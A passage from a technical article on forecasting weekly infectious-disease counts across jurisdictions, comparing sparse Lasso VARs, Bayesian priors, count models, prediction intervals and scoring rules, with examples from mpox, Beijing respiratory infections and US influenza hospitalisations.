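| 8, 25 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
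| 16, 4 | 1,024 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 52, 4 | 10,816 | 1.7 | 10.9 | 71 |

If $s$ stays at 16, going from eight to 52 jurisdictions multiplies the number of coefficients by 42 but the error limit by only 1.7. However, $s$ usually grows, because the equation for each new jurisdiction tends to need at least that jurisdiction's own lag. With two useful predictors per equation, the total error limit grows by a factor of 10.9, but it covers 6.5 times as many equations, so the limit per jurisdiction grows by a factor of only 1.7. If new jurisdictions also add links to the existing ones, as in the last column, the total limit grows faster than the number of coefficients, and the advantage of sparsity disappears.

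The formula is useful for such comparisons but not for predicting the size of the error. For a single series, raising the own-lag coefficient from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the factor $(Q/\alpha)^2$ by about 2,800, far more than the error grows in practice. Basu and Michailidis believe that the limit could be tightened for strongly dependent series. In their simulations with 200 predictors, the strength of the links between predictors considerably affected the Lasso's error in short series, but mattered less as the series grew longer. The theory also assumes stable series with normally distributed errors, assumptions that poorly fit small case counts during an outbreak.

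### Predictors that move together

We can distinguish the effects of different predictors only if changing their coefficients noticeably changes the fitted counts. With more predictors than rows, some changes leave the fit exactly the same. The restricted eigenvalue condition rules this out only for changes concentrated on a few predictors, since the Lasso tends to make errors of this kind when most true coefficients are zero. Basu and Michailidis proved that data from a stable VAR satisfy the condition with high probability if the series is long enough.

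Suppose two neighbouring counties have standardized counts with a correlation of 0.6. If an estimation error moves 0.1 from one county's coefficient to the other's, the resulting change in the fitted values has a variance of 0.1² × 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.008. With a correlation of 0.98, the variance is only 0.0004, so detecting the same error takes about 20 times as many weeks of data.

Choosing the wrong one of two counties often does little harm to a forecast, because either county gives nearly the same forecast while their counts move together. The mistake matters when an outbreak reaches only one of them. A cross lag should be most useful then, but the past data contain few such weeks, which makes it hard to learn which county to use.

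### Many coefficients that are small but not zero

Few pairs of jurisdictions have no connection at all, so a model with exact zeros is at best an approximation. *Regularized estimation in high-dimensional vector auto-regressive models using spatio-temporal information* (Wang, Safikhani and colleagues, 2023) shows that the Lasso can still work under weak sparsity, where no coefficient needs to be zero. The result requires that, for some cutoff, only a few coefficients are larger in absolute value and the absolute values of the rest have a small sum.

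For a system with eight jurisdictions, four lags and 100 rows to be roughly sparse, the number of large coefficients must be well below $T/\log(K^2p)$, or about 18, and the absolute values of the rest must add up to well below the square root of that limit, or about 4.2. Strong dependence lowers both limits. Suppose only the eight own lags at one week are large. If the other 248 coefficients average 0.002 in absolute value, they add up to about 0.5, and the system is roughly sparse. If they average 0.02, they are still small individually but add up to about 5, which is above the limit, so the system is not roughly sparse.

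*Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) notes that, in regression generally, approximate sparsity is often enough but is still a very strong assumption.

### A few hubs or one national wave

Sparsity is plausible when a few large cities seed outbreaks elsewhere, as could happen with an infection that travellers bring to those cities. If the count in each of 52 jurisdictions depends only on the previous counts there and in one hub, a VAR with one lag has 103 nonzero coefficients out of 2,704.

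Suppose instead that one national wave drives the counts in all 52 jurisdictions, as a winter influenza season might. Each week the wave is 0.8 times its previous level plus a random change. Each jurisdiction's count is the wave plus independent local noise, and the wave and the noise each have a variance of 1. The best forecast from last week's counts then gives every jurisdiction the same coefficient, which is only 0.015.

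| Last week's counts used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Own count | 1.68 |
| Own count and four others | 1.47 |
| All 52 | 1.37 |

Although all 52 counts matter equally, five provide most of the possible improvement because each contains information about the same wave. A Lasso forecast can therefore be reasonably good even when the true model is dense. But the choice of the other four counts is arbitrary, and the Lasso shrinks their coefficients.

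A better method here is to average the 52 counts and use last week's average as the only predictor, with a coefficient of about 0.79. The average is a simple estimate of a common factor, an unobserved movement that many series share. Factor models usually estimate it with principal components, which are weighted averages that capture as much of the series' joint variation as possible. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier work showing that ridge regression gives similar forecasts when predictors are strongly correlated.

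The same relationship is therefore dense in terms of the 52 counts but sparse if the average is one of the predictors. Such choices affect Lasso forecasts but not least squares forecasts. In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) measured how much they can matter in economic research. In a study of legal abortion and crime, a Lasso-based estimate of the effect on violent crime ranged from −0.109 to −0.216, depending on which redundant columns they dropped. Their tests also tended to reject sparsity in all three studies they examined.

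They recommend least squares unless the number of predictors is close to or above the number of observations. But they were estimating the effect of one variable, whereas a forecast includes the estimation error from every coefficient. In a VAR with 33 coefficients per equation and 100 observations, that error can raise the squared forecast error by about half, so some shrinkage is worthwhile even when there are far fewer predictors than observations.

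Pooling is another way to reduce noise when jurisdictions behave alike. The network model for NHS trusts pooled completely by giving all trusts the same two coefficients. Partial pooling instead moves each jurisdiction's coefficient toward the average. Suppose own-lag coefficients average 0.6 across counties, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one small county's estimate is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.15. Weighting the average and the county's estimate by their precision gives about 0.48. The Lasso would pull the estimate toward zero, although it is probably already too low, judging by the other counties.

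### The Minnesota prior

A Bayesian VAR starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which coefficient values are plausible before the forecaster looks at the data. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution for each coefficient. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, describe Litterman's Minnesota prior as a normal distribution with these variances:

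$$\text{own lag } \ell:\ \frac{v_{\text{own}}}{\ell^2} \qquad\qquad \text{cross lag } \ell:\ \frac{v_{\text{cross}}}{\ell^2}\cdot\frac{\hat\sigma_i^2}{\hat\sigma_j^2}$$

A smaller variance means stronger shrinkage, so the forecaster sets $v_{\text{own}}$ above $v_{\text{cross}}$ to shrink the cross-series coefficients more. The last fraction adjusts for differences in scale between the predicted series $i$ and the predictor $j$, using the error variances of their single-series autoregressions.

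If the predictors are uncorrelated and a least squares estimate has noise variance $n$, a prior with mean zero and variance $v$ multiplies the estimate by $v/(v+n)$. With $v_{\text{own}} = 0.04$, $v_{\text{cross}} = 0.01$, $n = 0.01$ and equal scales, least squares estimates of 0.30 become:

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lag | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Cross lag | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

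This is ridge regression with a different penalty for each coefficient, so it shrinks the coefficients without setting any of them exactly to zero. It can be fitted even when there are more coefficients than rows of data. For series that are not stationary, forecasters often centre the prior for the first own lag on 1 instead of zero, which shrinks the model toward the naive forecast, as one of the *VARX-L* penalties does.

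In simulations by Gruber and Kastner, Minnesota priors did best when all the true coefficients were nonzero, and priors designed for sparse models did best when most were zero. On US economic data, neither kind was best for every variable and period. Priors that adapted to individual coefficients but shrank a variable's own lags separately from the lags of other variables did best overall, which suggests that this separation is useful whether or not the model is sparse.

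Heaps, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* that when a dense model is fitted to a series that is short relative to the number of variables, the coefficients are so uncertain that their plausible values include some that make the system unstable. The forecast variance can then grow without limit as the horizon increases. The prior they propose allows coefficients to be zero but rules out unstable systems.

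### The "illusion of sparsity"

Economists have tested the sparsity assumption on their own data more thoroughly than disease forecasters have. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017) used a model in which each predictor has a probability $q$ of having a nonzero coefficient, and the nonzero coefficients come from a normal distribution. They estimated both $q$ and the variance of that distribution from the data, so the fitted model can have a few large coefficients, many small ones, or something in between.

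Only one of the six datasets, on crime in US states, was clearly sparse. The data on economic growth and on court rulings about property favoured models with all the predictors. For US industrial production, the most likely value of $q$ was about 0.23, or 30 of 130 predictors, but the data did not show which 30. Except on the crime data, models limited to five or ten predictors generally forecast worse than an average over many models of different sizes.

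Giannone and colleagues also found that the number of predictors the Lasso keeps is a poor guide to how many matter. In their simulations with 200 observations and 100 predictors, the Lasso set many coefficients to zero even when all 100 were nonzero. A short list of selected jurisdictions is therefore not evidence that only a few places influence one another.

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, replied that the model tends to give dense answers because it can hardly distinguish a coefficient near zero from one that is exactly zero. They added two columns of random numbers to five of the datasets. The model included these columns less than 4% of the time for crime, but about 55% of the time for economic growth. For US stock returns over the risk-free rate, it included one column 71% of the time and the other 48%. They then replaced the normal distribution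 for the coefficients with one that allows more large coefficients. With this change, only seven of the 130 predictors for industrial production had an inclusion probability above one half.

This weakens the evidence that economic data are dense but doesn't show that they are sparse. Fava and Lopes agree that forecasters should not assume sparsity without statistical evidence. The stock return data, with 68 yearly observations and 16 predictors, are the closest in size to the data from a new outbreak, and they contained almost no information about how many predictors matter. One or two years of weekly counts may be no more informative.

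### Relations that change during an epidemic

A VAR with fixed coefficients, whether sparse or dense, forecasts poorly when the right coefficients change over time, even if it includes the right predictors. Suppose cases grow by 50% a week early in an outbreak and later fall by 30% a week as people become immune or more careful. The right coefficient on last week's count is first 1.5 and then 0.7. If the model uses a fixed coefficient of 1.0, its forecast after a week with 100 cases is 100, which is 50 too low during the growth and 30 too high during the decline.

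Links between places can change too. If a new variant starts in a different city from the last one, the old hub's counts no longer give early warning. Ruiz, Bhattacharyya and Emerson (2023), in *Sparse estimation of parameter support sets for generalized vector autoregressions*, found such a change in a much slower system, the counts of eight groups of algae in 16,000 years of marine sediment. They fitted separate sparse models to the periods before and after the climate warmed about 11,700 years ago and estimated a different network for each. A direct Lasso fit gave a less clear result, with some links appearing in both periods.

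When coefficients change over time, forecasters can fit only recent weeks, and this is easier with a sparse model. Suppose a coefficient was 0.4 in the first 50 of 100 weeks and zero afterwards. With uncorrelated, standardized predictors and an error variance of 1, fitting all 100 weeks gives an estimate of about 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the squared forecast error. Fitting only the last 50 weeks avoids this but raises the error from estimation noise from about 0.01 to 0.02 per coefficient, so the increase is smaller when the model has fewer coefficients to estimate.

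| Coefficients in the equation | All 100 weeks | Last 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 33 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Dropping the older half of the data improves the forecast when the model has two coefficients but makes it much worse when the model has 33. The calculation assumes that the forecaster already knows which two predictors to use, and 50 weeks of data may not be enough for the Lasso to find them.

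### Choosing between sparse and dense models

Rolling evaluation is the most direct way to choose, with the Lasso, ridge and a model using the national average all forecasting the same weeks. Other patterns in the data also help:

| Pattern | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The same few places repeatedly peak before the others | Lasso |
| Most places rise and fall in the same week, and their average forecasts as well as separate cross lags | Common factor or ridge |
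| Own-lag coefficients are similar in most places | Pooling |
| The selected places change from week to week, but the forecasts barely do | Ridge or an average of several models |
| Leaving out older weeks improves the forecasts | A short fitting period with few coefficients |

A forecaster can also combine the two approaches by including each jurisdiction's own last count and the national average without a penalty, and applying the Lasso only to the individual lagged counts from other jurisdictions. The average then accounts for a national wave with one coefficient, and the Lasso adds a link between two places only if that link improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

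## Small counts, zeros and smoothed data

A VAR fitted by least squares or the Lasso treats a weekly count as a continuous number whose errors are about the same size every week. This does little harm in a city with hundreds of cases a week, but the approximation is poor when counts are as low as in San Diego County, which averaged 1.1 mpox cases a week in 2023.

### Where a normal distribution misfits

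If a forecast is 1.1 cases and the errors are normal with a variance of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 3.2 cases, and about 15% of the probability falls on negative counts. The forecast itself can also be negative. A model of weekly changes that predicts a fall of two cases after a week with one case gives a forecast of −1. Forecasters usually replace negative forecasts with zero, which raises the average forecast.

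The variance of counts also rises with their mean. If cases occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is then 1 in a week with one expected case and 5 in a week with 25. A forecast interval based on one pooled variance is too wide in quiet weeks and too narrow in an outbreak. Outbreak weeks also produce the largest errors, so those few weeks dominate a least squares fit.

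Cases of an infectious disease are not independent, so counts usually vary more than a Poisson model allows. The negative binomial distribution handles this overdispersion with an extra parameter, ψ, and has variance $\mu + \psi\mu^2$ for a mean of μ. San Diego County had a week with at least twelve cases in October 2023. With a constant mean of 1.1, the probability of such a week is about one in 300 million under a Poisson distribution and one in 300 under a negative binomial with ψ = 2. A rise in the mean presumably explains part of that week's count, but under a Poisson model it would have to explain nearly all of it.

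When a county averages 1.1 cases a week, a third of all weeks have no cases by chance, so a single zero is weak evidence that the virus has gone. If a county had no cases during the whole fitting period, the Lasso sets every coefficient in its equation to zero, and the forecast stays at zero even if its neighbours report hundreds of cases. The only remedy is to borrow information from places that have had outbreaks. *Learning from Neighbors with PHIBP* (2025) uses a Bayesian model to pool information across regions, including those that have always reported zero.

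### Square roots and logarithms

Forecasters often transform the counts before fitting a VAR to make the variance more even. For a transformation $g$, the variance of $g(y)$ is roughly the variance of $y$ times the squared slope of $g$ at the mean $\mu$. The slope of the square root is $1/(2\sqrt{\mu})$, so Poisson counts end up with a variance of about $\mu/(4\mu) = 1/4$ whatever their mean. The slope of the logarithm is $1/\mu$, so taking logs evens out the variance when the variance of the counts is proportional to $\mu^2$. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues give both results in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023). The logarithm of zero is undefined, so forecasters usually use $\log(1 + y)$.

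For Poisson counts, the variances are:

| Mean count | Untransformed | Square root | log(1 + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Without overdispersion, the square root stabilizes the variance well at mean counts of 25 and 100 but not at 1, and the logarithm overcorrects. With overdispersion of ψ = 0.1, the logarithm is the better choice. Its variance stays between about 0.1 and 0.15 at means of 25 and 100, while the variance of the square root roughly triples between those means.

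Neither transformation helps much when counts are tiny. On the log(1 + y) scale, going from 0 to 1 case is as large a step as going from 9 to 19, so a single case that occurs by chance looks like a doubling.

The logarithm also makes a cross lag multiply the forecast instead of adding a fixed number of cases. Suppose the forecast of log(1 + B) includes 0.4 times log(1 + A). If A's count rises from 9 to 19, the forecast of 1 + B is multiplied by $2^{0.4}$, or about 1.32. This adds 0.3 cases if the forecast for B would otherwise have been 0, and 16 if it would have been 49. But travellers who carry the virus from A to B should add about the same number of infections in both situations.

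### Converting a forecast back to cases

Suppose a model forecasts the logarithm of the count as $m$, with normal errors of variance $s^2$. Then $e^m$ is the median count, and the mean is larger:

$$\text{mean} = e^{m + s^2/2}$$

If the median is 10 cases and $s$ is 0.8, the mean is 13.8. The mean is higher because an error of +0.8 on the log scale adds 12 cases, while an error of −0.8 removes only 5.5. *Sparse directed network recovery from multivariate count time series* (Mathur, Keret and Shojaie, 2026) includes the same half-variance term in its formula for the average count. With a square-root transformation, the mean is $m^2 + s^2$, so a forecast of 1 on the square-root scale with a variance of 0.25 corresponds to a mean of 1.25 cases.

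Whether to correct the forecast from the median to the mean depends on how it will be used. The median minimizes the expected absolute error and the mean minimizes the expected squared error, so the correction should improve RMSE and may worsen MAE. Regional totals should be computed from the means, because medians of skewed counts generally do not add up to the median of their total. The correction is also sensitive to the estimate of $s$. If $s$ is 1.2 instead of 0.8, the mean is 20.5 cases.

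### Side effects of smoothing

Averaging neighbouring weeks reduces noise, but it also creates patterns that a VAR can mistake for the behaviour of the disease. Let $s_t$ be the average of the latest four counts. Three of the four weeks in $s_t$ are also in $s_{t-1}$, so they cancel in the difference:

$$s_t - s_{t-1} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-4}}{4}$$

If the counts are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, this difference has variance $\sigma^2/8$. The difference four weeks earlier contains $y_{t-4}$ with the opposite sign, so the two differences have covariance $-\sigma^2/16$ and correlation −0.5. The correlation is zero at lags 1, 2 and 3.

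A VAR fitted to these differences will therefore tend to have a negative coefficient on each series' own value four weeks earlier. With enough data, that lag alone explains 25% of the variance, and adding lags 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 raises this to 43%. The model explains this variance only because an unusually high count soon drops out of the average, and the counts themselves are still unpredictable.

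Forecasts should be scored against the raw counts rather than smoothed ones. When the target is a trailing four-week average two weeks ahead, two of the four weeks are already known to the forecaster, so the score gives partial credit for data that didn't need to be forecast.

A centred average causes a more serious problem because it also uses later weeks. Suppose a county has 2 cases every week until an outbreak brings 10 in each of the next two weeks. In the last week before the outbreak, the average of the latest four counts is 2, but a centred average of one earlier week, the current week and two later weeks is 6. If the forecaster smooths the whole series before cutting it off at the forecast date, the model's input includes part of the outbreak it is supposed to predict. The same applies to the benchmark if it uses the smoothed series. Craddock and colleagues, who used a centred four-week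 average, list the smoothing before the step that restricts the data to earlier weeks.

To avoid the leak, the forecaster has to cut off the raw series at each forecast date before smoothing it. The smoothing can then use only past weeks at the end of the series. The counts in a four-week trailing average are 1.5 weeks old on average, so the smoothed series rises late.

### Poisson regression with a Lasso penalty

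A model made for counts can use the raw data, because it allows for the noise in small numbers. In a Poisson autoregression, the count $y_{i,t}$ has a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu_{i,t}$, and

$$\log\mu_{i,t} = c_i + \sum_j b_{ij}x_{j,t}$$

where the $x_{j,t}$ are the past counts of all jurisdictions. The logarithm, called the link, keeps the mean positive. The Lasso version minimizes

$$\sum_t\big(\mu_{i,t} - y_{i,t}\log\mu_{i,t}\big) + \lambda\sum_j|b_{ij}|$$

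The first sum replaces the squared errors. A small error increases it by about $(y-\mu)^2/(2\mu)$, so an error of one case adds 25 times as much when the expected count is 4 as when it is 100. A few large outbreak weeks therefore have less influence than in least squares.

When the predictors are raw past counts, the log link can make iterated forecasts grow without limit. Suppose a single county follows $\log\mu_t = 1 + 0.1y_{t-1}$. After a week with 15 cases, the iterated forecasts are 12, 9 and 7. After a week with 25 cases, they are 33, 75 and about 4,700. Above 20 cases, each forecast exceeds the value before it, and the exponential function widens the gap at every step. Mark, Raskutti and Willett (2018), in *Network Estimation from Point Process Data*, point out that such models can diverge even when the coefficients are small.

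This instability also limits the theory. Hall, Raskutti and Willett (2016), in *Inference of High-dimensional Autoregressive Generalized Linear Models*, proved an upper limit on the error of the Lasso version. With $s$ nonzero coefficients, K series and $T$ weeks, the sum of squared errors in the coefficients is very likely to be below a constant times

$$\frac{s\,\log^6(KT)}{T}$$

As in the limit for ordinary VARs, the error is proportional to $s$ and to $1/T$. In simulations with 20 series and 100 to 400 time points, the error followed both patterns. But the sixth power of the logarithm is about 89,000 for eight jurisdictions and 100 weeks, so the formula cannot predict the size of the error. More importantly, the proof requires every coefficient to be zero or negative. That can suit neurons that inhibit one another, but in an epidemic it would mean cases in one county never lead to more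 cases in another.

Mark, with Hall's co-authors Raskutti and Willett, later allowed positive coefficients by capping the past counts. In the example, a cap of 15 keeps the forecast from exceeding 12 cases, however large the outbreak. The three found that the model can still recover the links between series if most counts stay below the cap, but epidemic forecasters are most interested in the weeks when counts exceed it. A milder solution is to use log(1 + y) of the past counts as predictors. The mean is then proportional to a power of (last week's count + 1), and with a single lag it cannot explode if the power is below 1.

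### Respiratory infections in Beijing

In *Multisource Early Warning Framework Integrating Regional Pathogen Surveillance and Baidu Index Data*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Lasso-Poisson regression with a log link to forecast Beijing's weekly total of notifiable respiratory infections. Their data ran from January 2023 to December 2025. The baseline model used the city's case counts from the previous four weeks, their average and the season. Nine other models added laboratory results from China's 31 provincial-level regions, searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu, or both, at lags of up to four weeks. They chose the Lasso penalty λ by rolling evaluation within the first 80% of the weeks and tested the forecasts on the rest.

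The best model combined selected laboratory and search data. One week ahead, its RMSE was 16,658 cases, compared with 62,965 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller two weeks ahead:

| Data added to the baseline | RMSE reduction, one week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Selected laboratory and search data | 73.5% | 33.6% |
| Laboratory data from neighbouring provinces | 57.3% | 27.3% |
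| All laboratory and search data | 55.8% | 13.0% |
| Search data | 55.6% | 5.5% |

Search data probably lose their value quickly because people search for symptoms they already have. The model with all the data did worse than the one with selected data at both horizons, so the Lasso did not fully make up for having too many predictors.

The 73.5% probably overstates what the extra data contribute. The test covered only about 30 weeks, including the highest peak in the series. In the quarter of weeks with the most cases, the baseline's RMSE was 126,000, about twice its MAE, which suggests one or two very large misses. A log link applied to raw counts higher than any in the fitting period could produce such misses, but Liu and colleagues do not investigate this. Every added data source cut the RMSE by at least 47%, and data from distant southern China, meant as a control, helped slightly more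 than data from neighbouring provinces. In the other weeks, the best model did worse than the baseline, with an RMSE of 6,170 compared with 5,640. A naive forecast would have been a useful second benchmark.

### Hidden infection rates

Another way to avoid the explosion is to apply the VAR to hidden rates instead of counts. Mathur and colleagues assume that the logarithms of the hidden rates follow a VAR with one lag, and that each count is a Poisson draw from its rate. A chance excess of cases then does not raise the next week's rate, and the usual eigenvalue condition guarantees stability. They estimate the relations between the hidden rates from averages of products of counts, then use a Lasso penalty to select links.

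Their theory covers many short, independent series, whereas a disease forecaster has one history of all the jurisdictions together. Their application, to 15 groups of invertebrates at 248 Danish freshwater sites, also shows that the selected links can depend on which sites are sampled. The full data gave 125 links between different groups, but only six appeared in at least 90% of 200 random subsamples of the sites.

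Both approaches treat counts in the same week as independent once the rates are known. In *Sparse estimation of multivariate Poisson log-normal models from count data*, Wu, Deng and Ramakrishnan (2018) let the rates have correlated errors. They put one Lasso penalty on the regression coefficients and another on the links between the errors, and applied the model to influenza-like illness in two Latin American countries.

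### The endemic–epidemic model

Held, Höhle and Hofmann proposed a model in 2005 that adds up infections from different places instead of multiplying their effects. Bracher and Held (2019), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, extended it to several lags. Each count has a negative binomial distribution with mean

$$\mu_{i,t} = \nu_{i,t} + \phi_{i,t}\sum_{d=1}^{p}u_d\sum_j w_{ji}\,y_{j,t-d}$$

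The endemic part, $\nu_{i,t}$, covers infections without a link to earlier reported cases. The rest is the epidemic part. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the share of jurisdiction $j$'s influence that goes to jurisdiction $i$, and $u_d$ is the share that acts after $d$ weeks. Both $\nu$ and $\phi$ can vary with the season. The forecast cannot be negative because none of its terms can be.

A free estimate of every spatial weight is usually unstable, according to Bracher and Held. They calculate the weights from a map instead:

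$$w_{ji} \propto (o_{ji}+1)^{-\rho}$$

Here $o_{ji}$ is the number of borders between the two places, and the weights from each place sum to 1. Suppose counties A, B and C lie in a row and ρ = 2. Before scaling, a county's weight is 1 for itself, 1/4 for an adjacent county and 1/9 for one two borders away. After scaling, B receives 18% of the influence of A and of C, and keeps 67% of its own. If last week's counts were 10, 2 and 4, with φ = 0.9, ν = 0.5 and one lag, the forecast for B is

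$$0.5 + 0.9\,(0.18\times10 + 0.67\times2 + 0.18\times4) \approx 4.0$$

The decay parameter ρ determines all the spatial weights, whether there are three counties or fifty. One more parameter can determine all the lag weights, for instance by making each lag's weight a fixed fraction of the previous lag's. This model resembles the network autoregression for NHS trusts, but it estimates from the data how fast influence declines with distance.

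In *hhh4*, a guide to software for the model, Meyer, Held and Höhle fit a simple version to weekly measles counts in 17 German districts in 2001 and 2002. It has seven parameters, while a VAR with one lag would have 306. Two districts had no cases, but the model could include them because all districts shared the same endemic level. About 76% of the fitted cases came from the district's own count in the previous week, 15% from the endemic part and 9% from adjacent districts. The estimated overdispersion, ψ, was 2.0. Replacing the negative binomial with a Poisson distribution removed one parameter but raised the AIC from 1,957 to 2,479, a much worse result.

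The low parameter count depends on the map being a good guide to the links between jurisdictions. Travel data can replace the map, as in a network autoregression. A Lasso could also select a link between distant cities that the map misses, if the evidence for it in the data were strong enough.

### Prediction intervals from a penalized model

An endemic–epidemic model gives a full distribution for next week's count, but a Lasso fit gives only a single number. There are three common ways to put an interval around the Lasso forecast.

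The residual bootstrap simulates many possible futures from past errors:

1. Fit the model and store its residuals, the differences between actual and fitted values.
2. Forecast one week ahead, pick a past week at random, and add that week's residuals to the forecasts. Using the same week for all jurisdictions preserves the correlation between them.
3. Treat the result as data and repeat until the desired horizon.
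4. Simulate a thousand such paths. The middle 95% of the simulated counts is the 95% interval.

This ignores the uncertainty in the coefficients. To include it, the forecaster can simulate whole past series from the model and refit the Lasso to each one, choosing λ again each time.

Lasso residuals can be too small or too large. A model with many predictors partly fits the noise, so its residuals are smaller than its future errors. For least squares with 10 coefficients and 50 rows, the average squared residual is about 20% below the true error variance, and the average squared forecast error is at least 20% above it. A nominal 95% interval then contains about 89% of outcomes. Shrinkage makes the residuals larger by leaving part of the predictable movement in them. These errors persist through an outbreak, but the bootstrap draws each week's error independently, so it understates how far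 counts can drift over several weeks. Most residuals also come from quiet weeks, which makes the intervals too narrow in an outbreak.

Another approach is to use the forecast as the mean of a count distribution. With a mean of 4 cases, the 95% interval is 1 to 8 under a Poisson distribution and 0 to 13 under a negative binomial with ψ = 0.5. For longer horizons, the forecaster can draw a count for next week, put it into the model and repeat for each later week. Bracher and Held treat the fitted parameters as exact when they do this, and note that allowing for parameter uncertainty would require a Bayesian fit. Treating the parameters as exact is riskier for a Lasso with 200 candidate predictors than for a model with seven parameters.

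Conformal methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The forecaster collects the absolute errors of past rolling forecasts at the same horizon and uses one of the largest as the half-width of the interval. With 39 past errors, the 36th smallest gives a 90% interval. Because these errors come from actual forecasts, they already reflect overfitting and shrinkage. The 90% coverage is guaranteed only if the next error is comparable to the earlier ones, which is doubtful when an outbreak follows a quiet year. To make the intervals widen with the counts, the forecaster can divide each error by the square root of the forecast plus one, then multiply the selected value by the same quantity for the new forecast. A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors, and with exactly 19 its width depends entirely on the largest.

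### Scoring intervals

Coverage alone is a poor score, since an interval from zero to a million always contains the outcome. The interval score also penalizes width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower is better. A miss by one case costs 20 points for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $M$ intervals with the median $m$:

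$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{M+\frac12}\Big(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{M}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\Big)$$

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains the weighted interval score (WIS), which the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub uses with 11 intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. For a forecast with no spread, WIS equals the absolute error, so average WIS is measured in cases and can be compared with mean absolute error (MAE).

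The table scores two forecasts with a mean of 4 cases, using only the 50% and 90% intervals.

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if 4 cases occur | WIS if 12 occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 4 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 8 | 0.34 | 6.34 |
| Negative binomial, ψ = 0.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 0 to 11 | 0.92 | 5.32 |

The narrow forecast scores better in the ordinary week and worse in the outbreak. If these were the only possible outcomes, it would score better on average as long as outbreaks made up less than about 36% of weeks.

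The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, can penalise surprises much more heavily than WIS. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 with one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. When the count is 190, the first forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score because it is more spread out. The second gets a lower, and so better, WIS because its intervals are closer to 190 (88.9 against 105.3; Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital planning beds would probably have been better off with the second forecast.

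Average WIS, like RMSE, depends mostly on large places and peak weeks. Bosse and colleagues therefore recommend also scoring forecasts after a transformation such as log(1 + y), so that the score measures relative error. In the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, scoring on the log scale changed the ranking of models and penalized them more for missing the start of a rise and less for missing the downturn after a peak. This is useful to a health department that wants early warning. In a county averaging one case a week, however, much of the score would depend on whether a week had no cases or one.

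## Forecast accuracy for influenza and dengue

CDC has run its FluSight influenza forecasting challenge in nearly every season since 2013–14. Each week, teams submit forecasts based on the incomplete counts available at the time, so they can't adjust a model to fit the outcome. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (Meyer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022–23 entry that drew on a penalized VAR of US states.

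### A VAR of US states

The VAR predicted weekly influenza hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. It had four lags and 52 series: the fifty states, Puerto Rico and the United States as a whole. The national series gave every equation a single predictor for a national wave. Meyer and colleagues fitted the model with the hierarchical own-other penalty, which lets each state's equation include longer lags of its own admissions than of other states' admissions.

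Meyer and colleagues had very little data. Hospitals in all states began reporting influenza admissions only in 2020, and the pandemic distorted the first counts, so they used only counts from July 2021 onward. By October 2022 they had about 65 weeks of data, which gave 61 rows for estimating the 209 coefficients in each equation.

To get a longer history, they used data on influenza-like illness (ILI), the percentage of outpatient visits for fever and respiratory symptoms, which go back to 2009 for most states. Nine states also had older hospital data. Pooling these nine, they estimated

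$$\log(1+H) = 0.483 + 0.593\,z$$

Here $H$ is weekly admissions per 100,000 people, and $z$ is the state's ILI percentage, transformed to have a normal distribution. A typical week, with $z = 0$, corresponds to 0.6 admissions per 100,000, and a week with $z = 2$ corresponds to 4.3. They applied the equation to every state with ILI data, which excluded Florida and Puerto Rico, and moved the results forward by 104 weeks so that the reconstructed seasons ended where the real data began. The extended VAR had 50 series and more than 500 weeks.

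The reconstruction got the timing of later seasons right but made their peaks too low. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the relation between ILI and admissions changes when influenza is intense. Regression would lower the peaks somewhat even if that relation stayed the same. The equation explains 52% of the variance, so its fitted values have only about 72% of the spread of the observed values on the log scale.

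### Results in 2022–23

The table gives RMSE relative to the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value. ARIMA, a single-series model that combines autoregression with differencing and past forecast errors, also used the added history. The ensemble is the weighted average of ARIMA and the VAR that the team submitted.

| Weeks ahead | VAR, no added history | VAR, added history | ARIMA | Ensemble |
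|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.056 | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.936 | 0.839 | 0.868 |
| 3 | 0.943 | 0.921 | 0.805 | 0.911 |
| 4 | 1.049 | 0.872 | 0.777 | 0.876 |

With the added history, the VAR beat the naive forecast at every horizon, though by only 2% one week ahead. ARIMA had clearly lower error than the VAR at every horizon, without using any other state's counts.

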